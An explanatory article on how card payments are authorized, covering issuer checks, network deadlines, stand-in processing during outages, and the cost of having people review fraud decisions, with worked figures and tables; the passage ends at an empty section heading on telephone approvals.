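# Card payment authorization: fraud decisions limited by both time and volume

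## How a card payment is approved and what happens afterwards

Card payment authorization is the exchange of messages in which the issuer, the bank or company that provided the card, approves or declines a purchase. It takes place before any money moves, usually while the buyer waits at a till or on a checkout page. Software handles the exchange and, during it, produces a fraud score, a number that ranks or estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. People do most of their work on card fraud before the payment, when they write the rules the software applies, or afterwards, when they investigate suspicious payments and decide disputes.

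### The parties and the path of a request

Suppose a shopper taps a credit card on a terminal to pay $80 for groceries. Taps accounted for 79 percent of face-to-face transactions on Visa cards worldwide, and 66 percent in the United States, according to Visa's annual report for the year to September 2025.

The shopper is the cardholder and the shop is the merchant. The issuer has given the cardholder a line of credit. The acquirer is a bank or processing firm that handles card payments for the merchant. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer and sets the rules that both must follow. Visa calls this the "four-party" model and does not count itself as one of the four.

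The terminal reads the card's chip by short-range radio and builds a message containing the card number, the amount, the merchant's identity and a one-time code that the chip computes for this purchase. The terminal sends the message to the acquirer, which passes it to the network. The network identifies the issuer from the leading digits of the card number and forwards the message to it. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and its reply returns to the terminal by the same route. The whole exchange must finish within seconds.

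When the terminal displays "approved", the issuer has set aside $80 of the shopper's credit and in effect told the merchant that it may hand over the groceries, but no money has moved yet.

### What the issuer checks

Before it replies, the issuer must check that the card is genuine, that the account has enough money or credit, and that the person using the card is the cardholder. These checks can fail independently. *Issuing authorizations*, a technical guide for businesses that issue cards through the payments company Stripe, lists separate reasons for declining a canceled or expired card, an account with insufficient funds, and a payment with the wrong PIN. It also lists suspected fraud as the reason for declining payments that Stripe's risk controls flag.

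For the $80 purchase, the issuer first checks the one-time code to confirm that the card is genuine. Only a chip holding the right secret key can produce the code, so a criminal who has copied only the card number cannot. The issuer then compares $80 with what remains of the credit line. The third check, whether the person paying is the cardholder, is the weakest. A PIN or a fingerprint on a phone gives some evidence of who is paying, but a tap with a plastic card often involves neither. A thief who took the card ten minutes ago can therefore pass the first two checks if enough credit remains.

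The fraud score helps fill that gap because it is based on how the payment compares with other payments and with known signs of fraud. The network can send the score with the request. Visa (2019) described a scoring system, Visa Advanced Authorization, that examined each payment in about one millisecond and gave the result to the cardholder's bank. The bank then approved the payment, declined it, or flagged it for follow-up with the account holder. An issuer may also run its own scoring software.

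So the network scores the payment, and the issuer decides whether to approve it. This is because the issuer bears the credit risk on the cardholder's account, while Visa does not issue cards or extend credit. If the issuer does not answer in time, however, the network can answer on its behalf, which is known as stand-in processing. Mastercard has gone further with On-Demand Decisioning. According to chief executive Michael Miebach's *2025 annual letter to shareholders*, the service approves payments in real time directly on the network and reduces false declines, which are genuine payments refused on suspicion of fraud.

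Issuers generally cannot reduce their workload by refusing whole classes of payment. Visa's April 2024 rulebook for its member banks requires an issuer to evaluate each properly submitted transaction (Visa, 2024). It forbids blanket refusals, such as declining every payment from one region or through one channel, unless there is an immediate fraud threat or the law or another Visa rule makes an exception. The rule does not require a person to do the evaluating. In Stripe's system, a business that wants to help decide each authorization connects a server to receive the requests, and the server has two seconds to reply.

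### Clearing and settlement

Authorization determines whether the purchase may go ahead. During clearing, which comes later, the acquirer presents the final record of the $80 sale to the issuer through the network. Settlement transfers the money between the two institutions. Clearing often happens within about a day of the purchase, though some debit payments and cash withdrawals combine authorization and clearing in one message.

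The merchant receives less than the full $80. The issuer pays the acquirer the purchase amount minus an interchange fee, and the acquirer pays the merchant the purchase amount minus a larger fee. If the interchange fee were $1.40 and the merchant's total fee $2.00, the issuer would pay the acquirer $78.60 and the merchant would receive $78.00. The acquirer would keep the 60-cent difference, from which it would pay network fees and its other costs. The shopper sees $80 on the statement and owes the issuer that amount.

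The gap between authorization and clearing is easiest to see when the final price is unknown at the start. When a driver uses a card at an American fuel pump, Stripe receives a $1 request to check the card's status and holds $100 by default. The actual amount arrives after the driver finishes fueling. A hotel may get approval for $100 and later request another $20 for room service. If the issuer declines the $20, the original $100 remains approved. If a merchant cancels a sale or never claims the money, the issuer eventually releases the hold.

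An issuer can do little to reverse an approval. Canceling the card stops later requests, but Stripe warns that a merchant's claim on an already approved authorization always succeeds. Visa likewise requires the issuer to pay the acquirer for a transaction with a valid card. If the issuer discovers fraud an hour after $80 of groceries have left the shop, it must usually go through the network's dispute process to recover the money, and it may lose.

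### Paying in person, paying remotely, and the main kinds of fraud

The grocery purchase is a card-present payment because the terminal reads the card itself, or a phone that stands in for it. In a card-not-present payment, the merchant receives the card details over the internet, by telephone or by post. No terminal reads a chip, and a correct card number is much weaker evidence than a chip read that the buyer has the card.

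Online payments now rely less on the card number itself. According to Visa, the share of its e-commerce transactions in which buyers typed in their details as guests fell from 44 percent in 2019 to 16 percent in 2025. The rest now use details that merchants keep on file or the payment buttons of digital wallets. More than half of Visa's e-commerce transactions use a token, a substitute for the card number that works only in the setting for which Visa issued it. Visa reports more than 35 percent less fraud on transactions with tokens, although some of that difference may come from which merchants and customers use them.

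The British consumer organization Which? says that after chip and PIN was launched in 2006 to combat card theft and cloning, criminals quickly turned to using stolen details remotely. Recent figures fit that account. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which compiles data from British banks and payment firms, records a fall in losses to counterfeit cards from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Remote purchases accounted for 71 percent of the value of UK card fraud in 2025 and 85 percent of the cases.

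| Kind of fraud on UK-issued cards, 2025 | Losses | Cases | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchase with stolen card details | £423.5m | 3,196,962 | about £130 |
| Lost or stolen card | £109.8m | 449,189 | about £240 |
| Takeover of an existing card account | £37.8m | 82,030 | about £460 |
| New card account in someone else's name | £16.1m | 21,141 | about £760 |
| Counterfeit card | £4.7m | 18,477 | about £250 |
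| Card intercepted in the post | £2.8m | 7,888 | about £350 |

Stolen cards, stolen card numbers and account takeover each defeat a different part of the issuer's checks. A thief with a stolen card has the real chip but no right to use it. A criminal with only a stolen card number has no chip, so looks for merchants that do not require one. Account takeover is harder to spot from the payment alone because the criminal controls the cardholder's genuine account and may have changed the phone number on file, in which case the bank's warnings go to the wrong person. Account takeover is far rarer than remote purchase fraud, but the average loss is more than three times as large.

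In another kind of fraud, known as first-party or "friendly" fraud, the real cardholder buys something, such as groceries, and some weeks later tells the bank that somebody else made the payment. The card, the credit and the cardholder are all genuine, and the cardholder says nothing false until the dispute. UK Finance's table doesn't show how common this is, because all its categories involve a criminal other than the account holder. The categories also don't cover every honest mistake, such as a customer failing to recognize a shop's trading name on a statement.

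Scams raise a similar difficulty. The cardholder makes the payment because a criminal has lied, perhaps about goods that do not exist, so checking the cardholder's identity offers little protection. Visa called scams the fastest-growing source of consumer harm when it announced its Spring 2026 threats report.

UK Finance puts card fraud of all these recorded kinds at only 0.057 percent of card turnover in 2025, or just under 6p in every £100. Its members still recorded 3.78 million cases, and in almost every one a customer had to report the fraud or replace a card.

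### Where a person can act

People can affect the fate of a card payment at four points:

1. Before the payment, staff at the issuer write the rules that software will apply to it. A business that issues cards through Stripe can set spending controls, for example on the amount or the category of a purchase.
2. During the payment, the cardholder may have to answer a challenge, a request to confirm the purchase in a banking app or with a code. Visa is piloting a version called Tap to Confirm for high-risk payments that an issuer might otherwise have declined. The cardholder taps the card to show that it is in their possession.
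3. After the decision, a fraud analyst may examine the payment. Fraud analysts are employees who look into suspicious payments, and they can contact the cardholder or block the card against further use.
4. If the cardholder disputes the payment, staff may have to weigh the evidence and decide whether to seek or contest a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment under the network's rules.

No employee of the issuer reviews and approves the $80 purchase at any of these points while the shopper waits. Visa's rules prevent this by forbidding issuers to reply with a referral, which neither approves nor declines a payment but sends it to a person for a decision. If an issuer sends a referral anyway, the network ignores it and decides by stand-in processing, using settings for that issuer.

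That prohibition prevents a bank on Visa's network from passing a doubtful payment to its staff today. But Visa wrote the rule and could change it, so the rule does not explain why the industry works this way. Two practical limits might explain it.

### The latency constraint and the volume constraint

The latency constraint is the limit on how long each decision can take. A person who needs longer to judge a payment than the buyer and the network will wait cannot approve it in time, even if it is the only payment that day.

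The volume constraint comes from the number of decisions and how much can be spent on each. If there are more payments than an affordable staff can examine, people cannot approve them one by one, even if every buyer is willing to wait a day.

Time and volume both appear to be serious limits on approving card payments. The shopper with the groceries expects an answer in seconds, and Visa alone processed 258 billion transactions in the year to September 2025. Mastercard processed more than 175 billion in 2025, according to the *2025 annual letter to shareholders* from its chair, Merit Janow. Because the two limits occur together, it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. A longer wait would ease the time limit without reducing the number of payments, while a larger staff could review more payments but no reviewer would think faster. The question is which limit keeps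 people from approving card payments one by one, and whether either would be enough to do so alone.

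## How long the decision may take and who sets the limit

Card fraud decisions normally take roughly a few hundred milliseconds, but the deadline is much longer. Visa gives an issuer ten seconds to answer a purchase request in most of the world and five seconds in Europe. This time limit is called the authorization window. Companies that run card programs for other businesses set shorter limits within it, and computing the fraud score takes only a small part of that shorter time.

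### Deadlines, typical times and company statements

Only some of the published figures are deadlines. Visa's April 2024 rulebook sets time limits for issuers, and Visa uses stand-in processing when an issuer misses them. Outside Europe, Visa also requires merchants and acquirers to wait at least 15 seconds before giving up on a shop payment, which leaves time for the issuer's answer to arrive. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) also require issuers to answer within a time limit, but the number of seconds is in a separate, unpublished manual.

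A business that offers cards through a provider has less than the issuer's full window to decide, because the provider must then pass the answer to the network. *Real-time decisions*, a guide for customers of the payments firm Increase, describes a single deadline for the customer's server to fetch the request, decide, and submit its decision. The limit in Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* is shorter, at two seconds.

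The figures under one second describe speed. *What AI builders can learn from fraud models*, a February 2026 VentureBeat article, gives a typical time for a payment to pass from the buyer's tap through Mastercard's network to the issuer. The fraud-scoring times come from Visa, Mastercard and FICO, which sell the scoring. Mastercard's time (2024) is for its Decision Intelligence Pro system, and FICO's, from its *Infographic*, is for Falcon, a fraud detection program for card issuers.

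| Step | Time | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant or acquirer waits before giving up on a shop payment | At least 15 seconds (not Europe) | Network rule | Visa |
| Issuer answers a cash machine withdrawal | 25 seconds; 5 in Europe | Network rule | Visa |
| Issuer answers a purchase request | 10 seconds; 5 in Europe | Network rule | Visa |
| US issuer's average answer over a month | At most 5 seconds | Network rule | Visa |
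| Business issuing cards through Increase decides | 4 seconds | Provider's rule | Increase |
| Business issuing cards through Stripe decides | 2 seconds | Provider's rule | Stripe |
| Payment travels from tap to issuer | Under 300 milliseconds | Typical time | *What AI builders can learn from fraud models* |
| Falcon scores the payment | 40 to 60 milliseconds | Company statement | FICO |
| Decision Intelligence Pro scores the payment | Under 50 milliseconds | Company statement | Mastercard |
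| Visa Advanced Authorization scores the payment | About 1 millisecond | Company statement | Visa, in 2019 |

These times cover different parts of the authorization, so they do not add up to one total. Mastercard's scoring happens within the 300-millisecond trip to the issuer. Stripe's two seconds and Increase's four fall within the issuer's share of the time, after the request has arrived. The companies' figures are also hard to compare because each company chooses where its measurement starts and ends.

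Scoring uses very little of the available time. Even 60 milliseconds is 3 percent of Stripe's two seconds and 0.6 percent of Visa's ten. The remaining time is for the other checks, slow connections and computers under heavy load. But an American issuer could not use all ten seconds on every payment, because its monthly average would be twice what Visa permits.

Ten seconds is enough time for a person to read an amount and a merchant's name and press a button, but not to do the checks that would make their approval useful, such as calling the cardholder or looking through the account's recent payments.

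### When the issuer misses the deadline

Suppose the issuer's computers stop responding just as the shopper taps a card to pay $80 for groceries. On Visa's network outside Europe, stand-in processing works as follows:

1. Visa forwards the request and waits up to ten seconds for the issuer's answer.
2. When the time runs out, Visa's software compares the payment with limits that the issuer set in advance.
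3. The software approves or declines the payment. If it approves, Visa generates an authorization code, which the acquirer must give to the merchant.
4. The reply includes a code for the source of the answer. Fiserv's *Stand-in Details*, a technical page from a payment processor, lists separate codes for an answer from the issuer, a stand-in answer after a timeout, and a stand-in answer because the issuer was unavailable.
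5. If the merchant's system has already given up when an approval arrives, the merchant must send a reversal to cancel it.

Stand-in processing is as old as Visa's processing network and takes milliseconds once it begins, according to the Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*.

The preset limits can be crude. In PYMNTS's *How AI Helps Visa ‘Step In’ (Smartly) When Issuers Go Offline*, Gourab Basu, a Visa vice president, gave the example of a $500 limit for all the cards in a portfolio. Under that limit, the $80 of groceries would go through even if a thief were buying them, and a $900 laptop would not, even for a customer who often spends that much.

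Issuers tend to set these limits cautiously. *Smarter STIP*, by Visa researchers, reports that stand-in processing approved 67 percent of payments, compared with 93 percent when issuers answered for themselves. It also reports 101 million payments a year during issuer outages. If the 26-point gap held across all of them, cautious limits would cause about 26 million extra refusals a year. In February 2019, a large Canadian processor was offline for eight hours, and stand-in processing declined all 600,000 payments. A month earlier, during a three-hour outage at one of Latin America's largest banks, the approval rate was 49 percent.

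#### Smarter STIP

In October 2020 Visa introduced Smarter STIP (stand-in processing), an alternative to the preset limits. It uses a machine-learning model to predict how the issuer would have responded. It is not a fraud model, because most payments that issuers decline exceed a spending limit or the available balance. Visa cannot check either with the issuer during an outage, so the model bases its prediction on the account's history.

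Visa trained the model on six months of data covering billions of payments. It mostly used payments that issuers had decided themselves, because outages supply too few examples and no reliable record of the right answer. The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes an account's past payments in order and carries information forward from each to the next. Visa built separate versions for six regions.

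Visa reports that the model matches issuers' decisions more than 95 percent of the time. Issuers approve 93 percent of payments on average, so a program that approved everything would match them about 93 percent of the time on an ordinary mix of payments. The match rate alone therefore doesn't show how well the model identifies the 7 percent that issuers would refuse, which is the more useful test. Visa says other measures of accuracy were similarly stable over six months, and that the model's overall approval rate stayed within about one percentage point of the issuers' on average.

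Visa also reports that during a real outage at a European bank, approval rates rose by more than 30 percent for card-not-present payments and by 20 percent for face-to-face ones. These increases do not by themselves show that the additional approvals were sound.

#### Who pays for a late answer

An issuer that misses the deadline may have to pay for a fraud it never had a chance to assess. Under Mastercard's rules, the issuer is liable for every payment that stand-in processing approves. It generally cannot avoid this risk by setting its stand-in limits to zero, because Mastercard sets minimums. In the European Economic Area, the UK and Gibraltar, an issuer may choose another company to carry its messages, but that company must also provide a backup that can approve payments.

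Mastercard's penalties also discourage issuers from letting the deadline pass while staff examine doubtful payments. In Europe, an issuer's performance is substandard if timeouts and certain other failures affect more than 1 percent of its transactions in two months out of any six. Elsewhere the threshold is generally 2 percent for two consecutive months, but it covers only cash machine transactions and purchases with Maestro, a Mastercard debit brand. Mastercard may charge $15,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for a third. Those sums are small for a bank, and the greater deterrent is probably that stand-in processing would answer the request before the staff had finished.

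Other companies along the route use automatic fallbacks too. Increase declines by default if its customer's server is late, while Stripe approves or declines according to settings the customer chose beforehand. Mastercard has another backup, X-Code, for when neither the issuer nor stand-in processing can decide. It extended X-Code to payments with certain tokens in June 2026, according to SoFi Tech Solutions' *Card Network Mandates*.

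### When the network itself fails

Stand-in processing offers less protection when the fault is in the network that provides it, as happened to Visa in Europe on June 1, 2018.

A component in Visa's main UK data center partly failed that afternoon, in a way that prevented the backup switch from taking over. Electronic Payments International reported that the faulty system kept trying to synchronize messages with the second data center, where a backlog built up and slowed new payments. According to Tech Monitor, Visa admitted to Parliament that it had no software to detect such a failure automatically.

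The disruption lasted from 2:35 p.m. until 12:45 a.m. Visa's European systems received 51.2 million transactions during that time, and 5.2 million of them (about 10 percent) failed, according to Finextra's *Visa says 5.2m payments failed during 10 hour outage*. The UK accounted for 2.4 million of the failures.

People could not have taken over the decisions. The failures averaged about 8,500 a minute, so spending one minute on each would have required about 8,500 people working at once. More staff at the banks would not have solved the problem, because the fault was in the system that carried requests to the banks and answers back. People could instead repair the system and find other ways to pay. Visa debit cards still worked at cash machines on the UK's LINK network, but the Payment Systems Regulator noted that this may not have been clear to consumers. Some merchants temporarily stopped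 taking all cards, including those of other networks.

The Bank of England (2019) took supervisory action over the outage and recorded that Visa Europe had accepted all the recommendations of an independent review. Dina (2026) reported in *A scheduled update declined Mastercards across Australia* that a scheduled update at Mastercard caused card payments to be refused across Australia on August 15, 2026. Cash was the fallback for shoppers in both outages, and Commonwealth Bank said its cash machines remained available during the Australian one, according to The Straits Times' *Mastercard payments being declined in Australia, bank says* (2026).

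### Where the limits come from

Physics explains little of the deadline, because it sets a minimum time for an answer rather than a maximum. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a message to the far side of the world and back takes at least a fifth of a second, and equipment along the route adds more.

Visa chose the ten-second limit and could set a different one. Its rulebook gives an issuer 25 seconds to answer a cash machine request in the United States but five seconds for the same kind of request in Europe. *System, Method, and Computer Program Product for Dynamic Authorization Response Timeout*, a patent document, describes a timer that can give an issuer extra time beyond the standard limit before stand-in processing begins, so a longer window is technically possible.

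A network has good reason to keep the time limit for decisions short, because the same limit applies to many shops with queues. Suppose a supermarket till serves one customer every two minutes, or 30 an hour. If each payment took an extra minute, the till would serve only 20 an hour, and the shop would need 50% more tills to serve the same number of customers. Customers in the queue who pay cash would also wait longer.

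Online, the limit comes from the buyer's patience rather than a queue. If a payment page hangs for a minute, the shopper may close it, try another card or press the button again. But an online shop can also accept an order and email the buyer later, which a supermarket cannot do because the customer takes the groceries away immediately.

Visa's table of time limits distinguishes purchases, cash withdrawals and certain direct transfers, but allows no extra time for an expensive purchase or for goods that won't ship until the next day.

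### Which purchases could wait longer

Without the network rule, the time available would depend on what the buyer receives and when. The waiting times below are rough estimates based on the circumstances of each sale.

| Purchase | How long the decision could wait | What waiting would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ride through a transit gate | Under a second if the gate stays shut; a day or more if it opens first | A crowd at the gate, or an occasional unpaid fare |
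| Groceries at a supermarket till | Several seconds, perhaps half a minute | Longer queues or more tills |
| Download | Minutes, perhaps an hour | Buyers who give up or go elsewhere |
| Goods shipped tomorrow | Until the parcel leaves | Stock set aside for orders that fail |
| Monthly subscription | Several days | Late income for the merchant, and perhaps an interruption in service |
| $50,000 watch | An hour in the shop; days if the shop delivers it | An annoyed buyer, or a lost sale |

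An issuer can take longer to decide on a transit fare than on a supermarket purchase, even though the gate must open without delay, because the transit operator can open it after a quick check of the card and ask for approval later. If the issuer then declines, the operator loses only a fare. Under Visa's rules, the official date of a transit transaction is the last day of travel, and the operator can try again after a refusal. For a fare known in advance, it may make up to two further requests within 14 days. It can collect the original fare if the issuer approves a request that includes it.

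Mastercard also permits some chip payments without any message to the issuer. The card's chip can approve a purchase within an offline limit set in the terminal. The issuer has made its decision in advance by how it programmed the card.

Buying a download involves no checkout line or shipping, but the merchant loses control of the file as soon as the buyer has it. If the merchant delays the file for an hour, a buyer who wanted a film for the evening may go elsewhere. For a $3 song, even a brief manual review could cost more than the sale is worth.

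When goods ship the next day, a fraud decision could take all night without delaying the parcel. Visa already dates such a sale no earlier than the day of shipping, and Mastercard gives a merchant up to 30 days to submit the final charge after a preauthorization, which is an approval for a sale that may still change or fall through. The issuer still has to answer the original request within seconds, but the merchant's staff may then take longer to examine a suspicious order before shipping it. A clear disadvantage of a slower answer from the issuer is that a buyer whose card was declined overnight would have to supply another one in the morning.

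When a monthly subscription renews, no customer is waiting at a till and the merchant knows the date in advance, so it could request approval several days early to give the issuer time to decide. Under current rules, the merchant can get a similar effect by retrying a refused payment. Visa allows up to 15 attempts in 30 days after many kinds of refusal, including those for insufficient funds and suspected fraud. If the merchant keeps the service running in the meantime, the customer may not notice the delay.

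The $50,000 watch is the strongest case for a slow decision, because the possible loss is large and a buyer spending that much may well accept an hour's delay while someone checks. Visa's time limit applies to each request, but a purchase can involve more than one. The issuer can decline the first request, the buyer can call the issuer from the shop, and the merchant can then submit the payment again. An employee of the issuer might spend twenty minutes on the case between the two requests, while the issuer's software answers each in less than a second.

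## How many decisions there are and what human review would cost

Twenty minutes of an employee's time costs little compared with a $50,000 watch, but most card payments are small, and there are hundreds of billions of them a year. Having people spend 30 seconds on every payment Visa processes would take about 1.3 million full-time employees and cost about $47 billion a year, or 17 cents per payment. Fraud costs an average of about 3 cents per payment, so reviewing every payment would cost more than it could save, even on a much smaller network.

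### The number of payments

Visa processed 281.3 billion transactions in the year to September 2026, up 9 percent, according to 金融界's *Visa(V.US)Q4营收同比增长13%至121亿美元 跨境支付交易额增长14%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's annual results. That is about 771 million a day, or 8,900 a second. The total includes cash withdrawals. It only approximates the number of authorization decisions, because a single hotel stay or retried subscription payment can involve several requests.

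Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 329 billion Visa-branded transactions in fiscal 2025. Visa itself processed 257.5 billion of them, as other networks also carry some payments on Visa cards. Mastercard's total for 2025 was more than 175 billion. The Nilson Report (2026), a trade publication, projects 1.146 trillion purchases across the seven global card brands in 2030, 35.7 percent more than in 2025. That implies about 845 billion in 2025.

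### How much fraud there is to prevent

Card fraud losses worldwide were $33.41 billion in 2024, according to the Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). Card volume, including cash withdrawals, was $51.92 trillion, so losses were 6.43 cents per $100, down from 6.58 cents in 2023. The total includes losses to merchants and payment processors as well as issuers, so an issuer that counts only its own losses would gain less from a review.

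The rate varies widely. The United States had 26 percent of the volume and 42 percent of the losses, which works out at about 10 cents per $100, twice the rate elsewhere. Indue's *Australian Payment Fraud 2025 Report* (2025) gives an overall rate of 7.9 cents per $100 for Australia in 2024. Rates can differ much more within a country. *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*, from the Australian payments industry body AusPayNet, separates online purchases at overseas merchants from those at domestic ones.

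| Cards and payments | Period | Fraud per $100 spent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 2024 | 6.4 cents | Nilson Report |
| United States | 2024 | About 10.2 cents | Calculated from Nilson Report |
| Rest of the world | 2024 | About 5.1 cents | Calculated from Nilson Report |
| UK-issued cards | 2025 | 5.7 pence per £100 | UK Finance |
| Australian cards, all payments | 2024 | 7.9 cents | Indue |
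| Australian cards, online at domestic merchants | Year to June 2025 | 7.5 cents | AusPayNet |
| Australian cards, online at overseas merchants | Year to June 2025 | $1.08 | AusPayNet |

Visa's *Operational Performance Data* (2026) records 332.4 billion purchases worth $15.3 trillion in the year to June 2026, or about $46 each. At the worldwide rate of 6.43 cents per $100, the expected fraud loss on a $46 purchase is 3.0 cents. Including cash withdrawals raises the average transaction to about $51 and the expected loss to 3.3 cents.

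### Thirty seconds on every payment

Suppose that a reviewer takes 30 seconds over each payment, works 1,800 hours a year and earns $20 an hour. The time and the wage are assumptions, and the wage leaves out offices, managers and training. For Visa's fiscal 2026 total, the calculation is:

1. 281.3 billion payments at 30 seconds each take 2.34 billion hours.
2. At 1,800 hours per worker, that is 1.3 million full-time workers.
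3. At $20 an hour, their pay comes to $46.9 billion.
4. Divided among the payments, that is 16.7 cents each.

Visa's net revenue for the same year was $45.9 billion, so the reviewers' pay would have used up all of it. Reviewing a payment would cost more than five times the expected fraud loss on a $46 purchase. Even if the reviewers caught every fraud and never refused a genuine customer, they would cost about 14 cents more per payment than they saved.

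Changing the assumptions changes the bill a great deal:

| Time per review | Hourly wage | Workers | Annual cost | Cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $5 | 434,000 | $3.9 billion | 1.4 cents |
| 10 seconds | $20 | 434,000 | $15.6 billion | 5.6 cents |
| 30 seconds | $5 | 1.3 million | $11.7 billion | 4.2 cents |
| 30 seconds | $20 | 1.3 million | $46.9 billion | 16.7 cents |
| 30 seconds | $40 | 1.3 million | $93.8 billion | 33.3 cents |
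| 5 minutes | $20 | 13 million | $469 billion | $1.67 |

Only a ten-second review at $5 an hour costs less than the 3 cents at stake. It would pay for itself if reviewers stopped nearly half of all fraud by value, which seems unlikely in so little time.

The 3 cents covers only the fraud that gets past existing software. If people replaced the software, they would also have to catch the fraud it now blocks. Visa reports that in 2025 it blocked over 400,000 more fraudulent online payments a day than in 2024, nearly double the 2024 number, which implies a total of more than 800,000 a day. If those payments averaged $46, they would add about 5 cents to the expected loss on each payment Visa processed. That would bring the loss to roughly 8 cents, still only half the cost of a 30-second review. The true figure could be higher because issuers block fraud too and weaker defenses would attract more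 criminals.

### Busy moments

A workforce of 1.3 million would have about 268,000 reviewers working at once on average, because payments arrive day and night and each employee works only 1,800 of the 8,760 hours in a year. That is just enough to handle 8,900 payments a second.

Payments don't arrive evenly, though. Visa's systems can process over 65,000 transactions a second, according to Morningstar's company profile *Visa Inc*. That figure is a capacity, not a measured peak. At that rate, 30-second reviews would keep 1.95 million people busy at once. If only the 268,000 reviewers needed at the average rate were on duty, they would fall about 3.4 million payments behind in one minute.

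A large volume of decisions costs more to review when the deadline is short. If every decision could wait until the next day, reviewers could catch up overnight, and issuers would need only enough staff for the average load. If shoppers are waiting at tills, issuers must staff for the busiest moment and pay many of those reviewers to sit idle the rest of the time.

### Why the number of payments is not the obstacle

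The 1.3 million reviewers needed would be about 37 times as many people as Visa employs, but issuers make the decisions and could divide the work. Visa's network connects nearly 14,500 financial institutions, so each would need about 90 reviewers on average, although the largest banks would need thousands.

The money available for review also grows with the number of payments. The table below uses Visa's results for fiscal 2023 to 2025, from its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), and the fiscal 2026 results reported by 金融界. The review cost assumes 30 seconds per review and $20 an hour in every year.

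| Fiscal year | Transactions | Cost of reviewing all of them | Visa's net revenue | Net revenue per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 212.6 billion | $35.4 billion | $32.7 billion | 15.4 cents |
| 2024 | 233.8 billion | $39.0 billion | $35.9 billion | 15.4 cents |
| 2025 | 257.5 billion | $42.9 billion | $40.0 billion | 15.5 cents |
| 2026 | 281.3 billion | $46.9 billion | $45.9 billion | 16.3 cents |

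Transactions grew by 32 percent over these three years and revenue by 41 percent, so human review of every transaction became slightly more affordable.

Visa's revenue is also only part of what merchants pay to accept cards. American merchants paid $172 billion in processing fees on $11.24 trillion of purchases in 2023, according to the Nilson Report (2026). That is about 1.5 percent, or roughly $1 on the average American Visa purchase of $65. A 17-cent review would cost about a sixth of that fee. Banks and merchants would resist this cost, but the card business could afford it if the reviews were worth having.

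Suppose a small issuer's customers make 1,000 payments a day, averaging $46. Reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would take a little over eight hours, so one employee could nearly do it in a working day. The employee's time would cost about $167 a day, but the expected fraud would be only about $30, so the issuer would lose money on the reviews even though it could easily staff them.

### When a review pays for itself

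What matters is the cost of one review compared with the loss it can be expected to prevent. Take a payment that software would otherwise approve. Let *p* be the chance that it is fraudulent, *A* the amount lost if the fraud succeeds, *d* the chance that the reviewer stops a fraudulent payment, and *C* the cost of the review. If reviewers never refuse genuine payments, a review pays for itself when

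*p* × *d* × *A* > *C*

At $20 an hour and with a reviewer who stops every fraud, the lowest chance of fraud that justifies a review is as follows:

| Payment | Length of review | Cost of review | Lowest chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 song | 30 seconds | 17 cents | 1 in 18 |
| $46 average purchase | 30 seconds | 17 cents | 1 in 276 |
| $80 of groceries | 30 seconds | 17 cents | 1 in 480 |
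| $80 of groceries | 5 minutes | $1.67 | 1 in 48 |
| $50,000 watch | 20 minutes | $6.67 | 1 in 7,500 |

If the reviewer stops only half of the frauds, the chance of fraud needed to justify a review doubles. A five-minute review of the grocery purchase would then be worthwhile only if the chance of fraud were at least 1 in 24.

Worldwide, fraud takes about $1 in every $1,555, or 6.4 cents per $100. If every payment carried that average risk, a flawless 30-second review would save more than it cost only on payments above about $259, and a five-minute review only on payments above about $2,590. The Nilson Report projects losses of $48.5 billion in 2034 on a volume of $84.8 trillion, or 5.7 cents per $100. If that proves right, reviewing an ordinary payment will be harder to justify, even though total losses will be higher.

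Reviewers also make mistakes with genuine customers. To include these, let *f* be the chance that a reviewer refuses a genuine payment and *M* the cost of that false decline to the issuer. The condition becomes

*p* × *d* × *A* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

If a reviewer wrongly refuses 2 in 100 genuine payments and each refusal costs the issuer $5 in lost fees and goodwill, these mistakes add almost 10 cents to the cost of every review. For the groceries, a 30-second check would then break even at a fraud chance of about 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 480. On a low-risk payment, wrong refusals could easily cost more than the fraud.

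When the software would otherwise decline a payment, any fraud would be stopped without review, so a reviewer helps only by approving genuine purchases. Review is worthwhile if the value of those purchases exceeds the combined cost of the review and any fraud the reviewer lets through.

### Reviewing the most suspicious 1 percent

An issuer can catch more fraud for each dollar spent on review by sending people only the payments most likely to be fraudulent. One percent of Visa's fiscal 2026 total is 2.8 billion payments. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 13,000 full-time workers and cost $469 million, or 1 percent of Visa's net revenue. At five minutes each, it would take about 130,000 workers and cost $4.7 billion.

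Whether this pays depends on how much of the fraud falls within that 1 percent. If it contained half of all losses, the average loss per reviewed payment would be 50 times the overall average of 3 cents, or about $1.48. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares, assuming that reviewers cost $20 an hour and make no mistakes, and that the software would otherwise approve the payments they review.

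| Share of fraud losses in the most suspicious 1 percent | Expected loss per reviewed payment | Longest review that pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $0.59 | 1 minute 47 seconds |
| 50 percent | $1.48 | 4 minutes 27 seconds |
| 80 percent | $2.38 | 7 minutes 8 seconds |

If the reviewers stop only half of the frauds, these times are halved as well.

Australian figures suggest that even a crude rule for choosing which purchases to review can help. Online purchases from overseas merchants make up 3 percent of spending on Australian cards but 52 percent of fraud, AusPayNet reports. At their fraud rate of $1.08 per $100, the expected loss on a $46 purchase is about 50 cents. That would justify a 30-second review of every such purchase, if the reviewers were accurate enough, but not a five-minute one. A good fraud score should do better because it can also distinguish among overseas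 purchases.

The 1 percent cutoff is arbitrary. The group's average can look favorable even when the payments near the bottom are not worth reviewing. An issuer would do better to start with the payments where a reviewer can prevent the largest expected loss and work down until the next review would cost more than it saves.

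## When people approved card purchases by telephone

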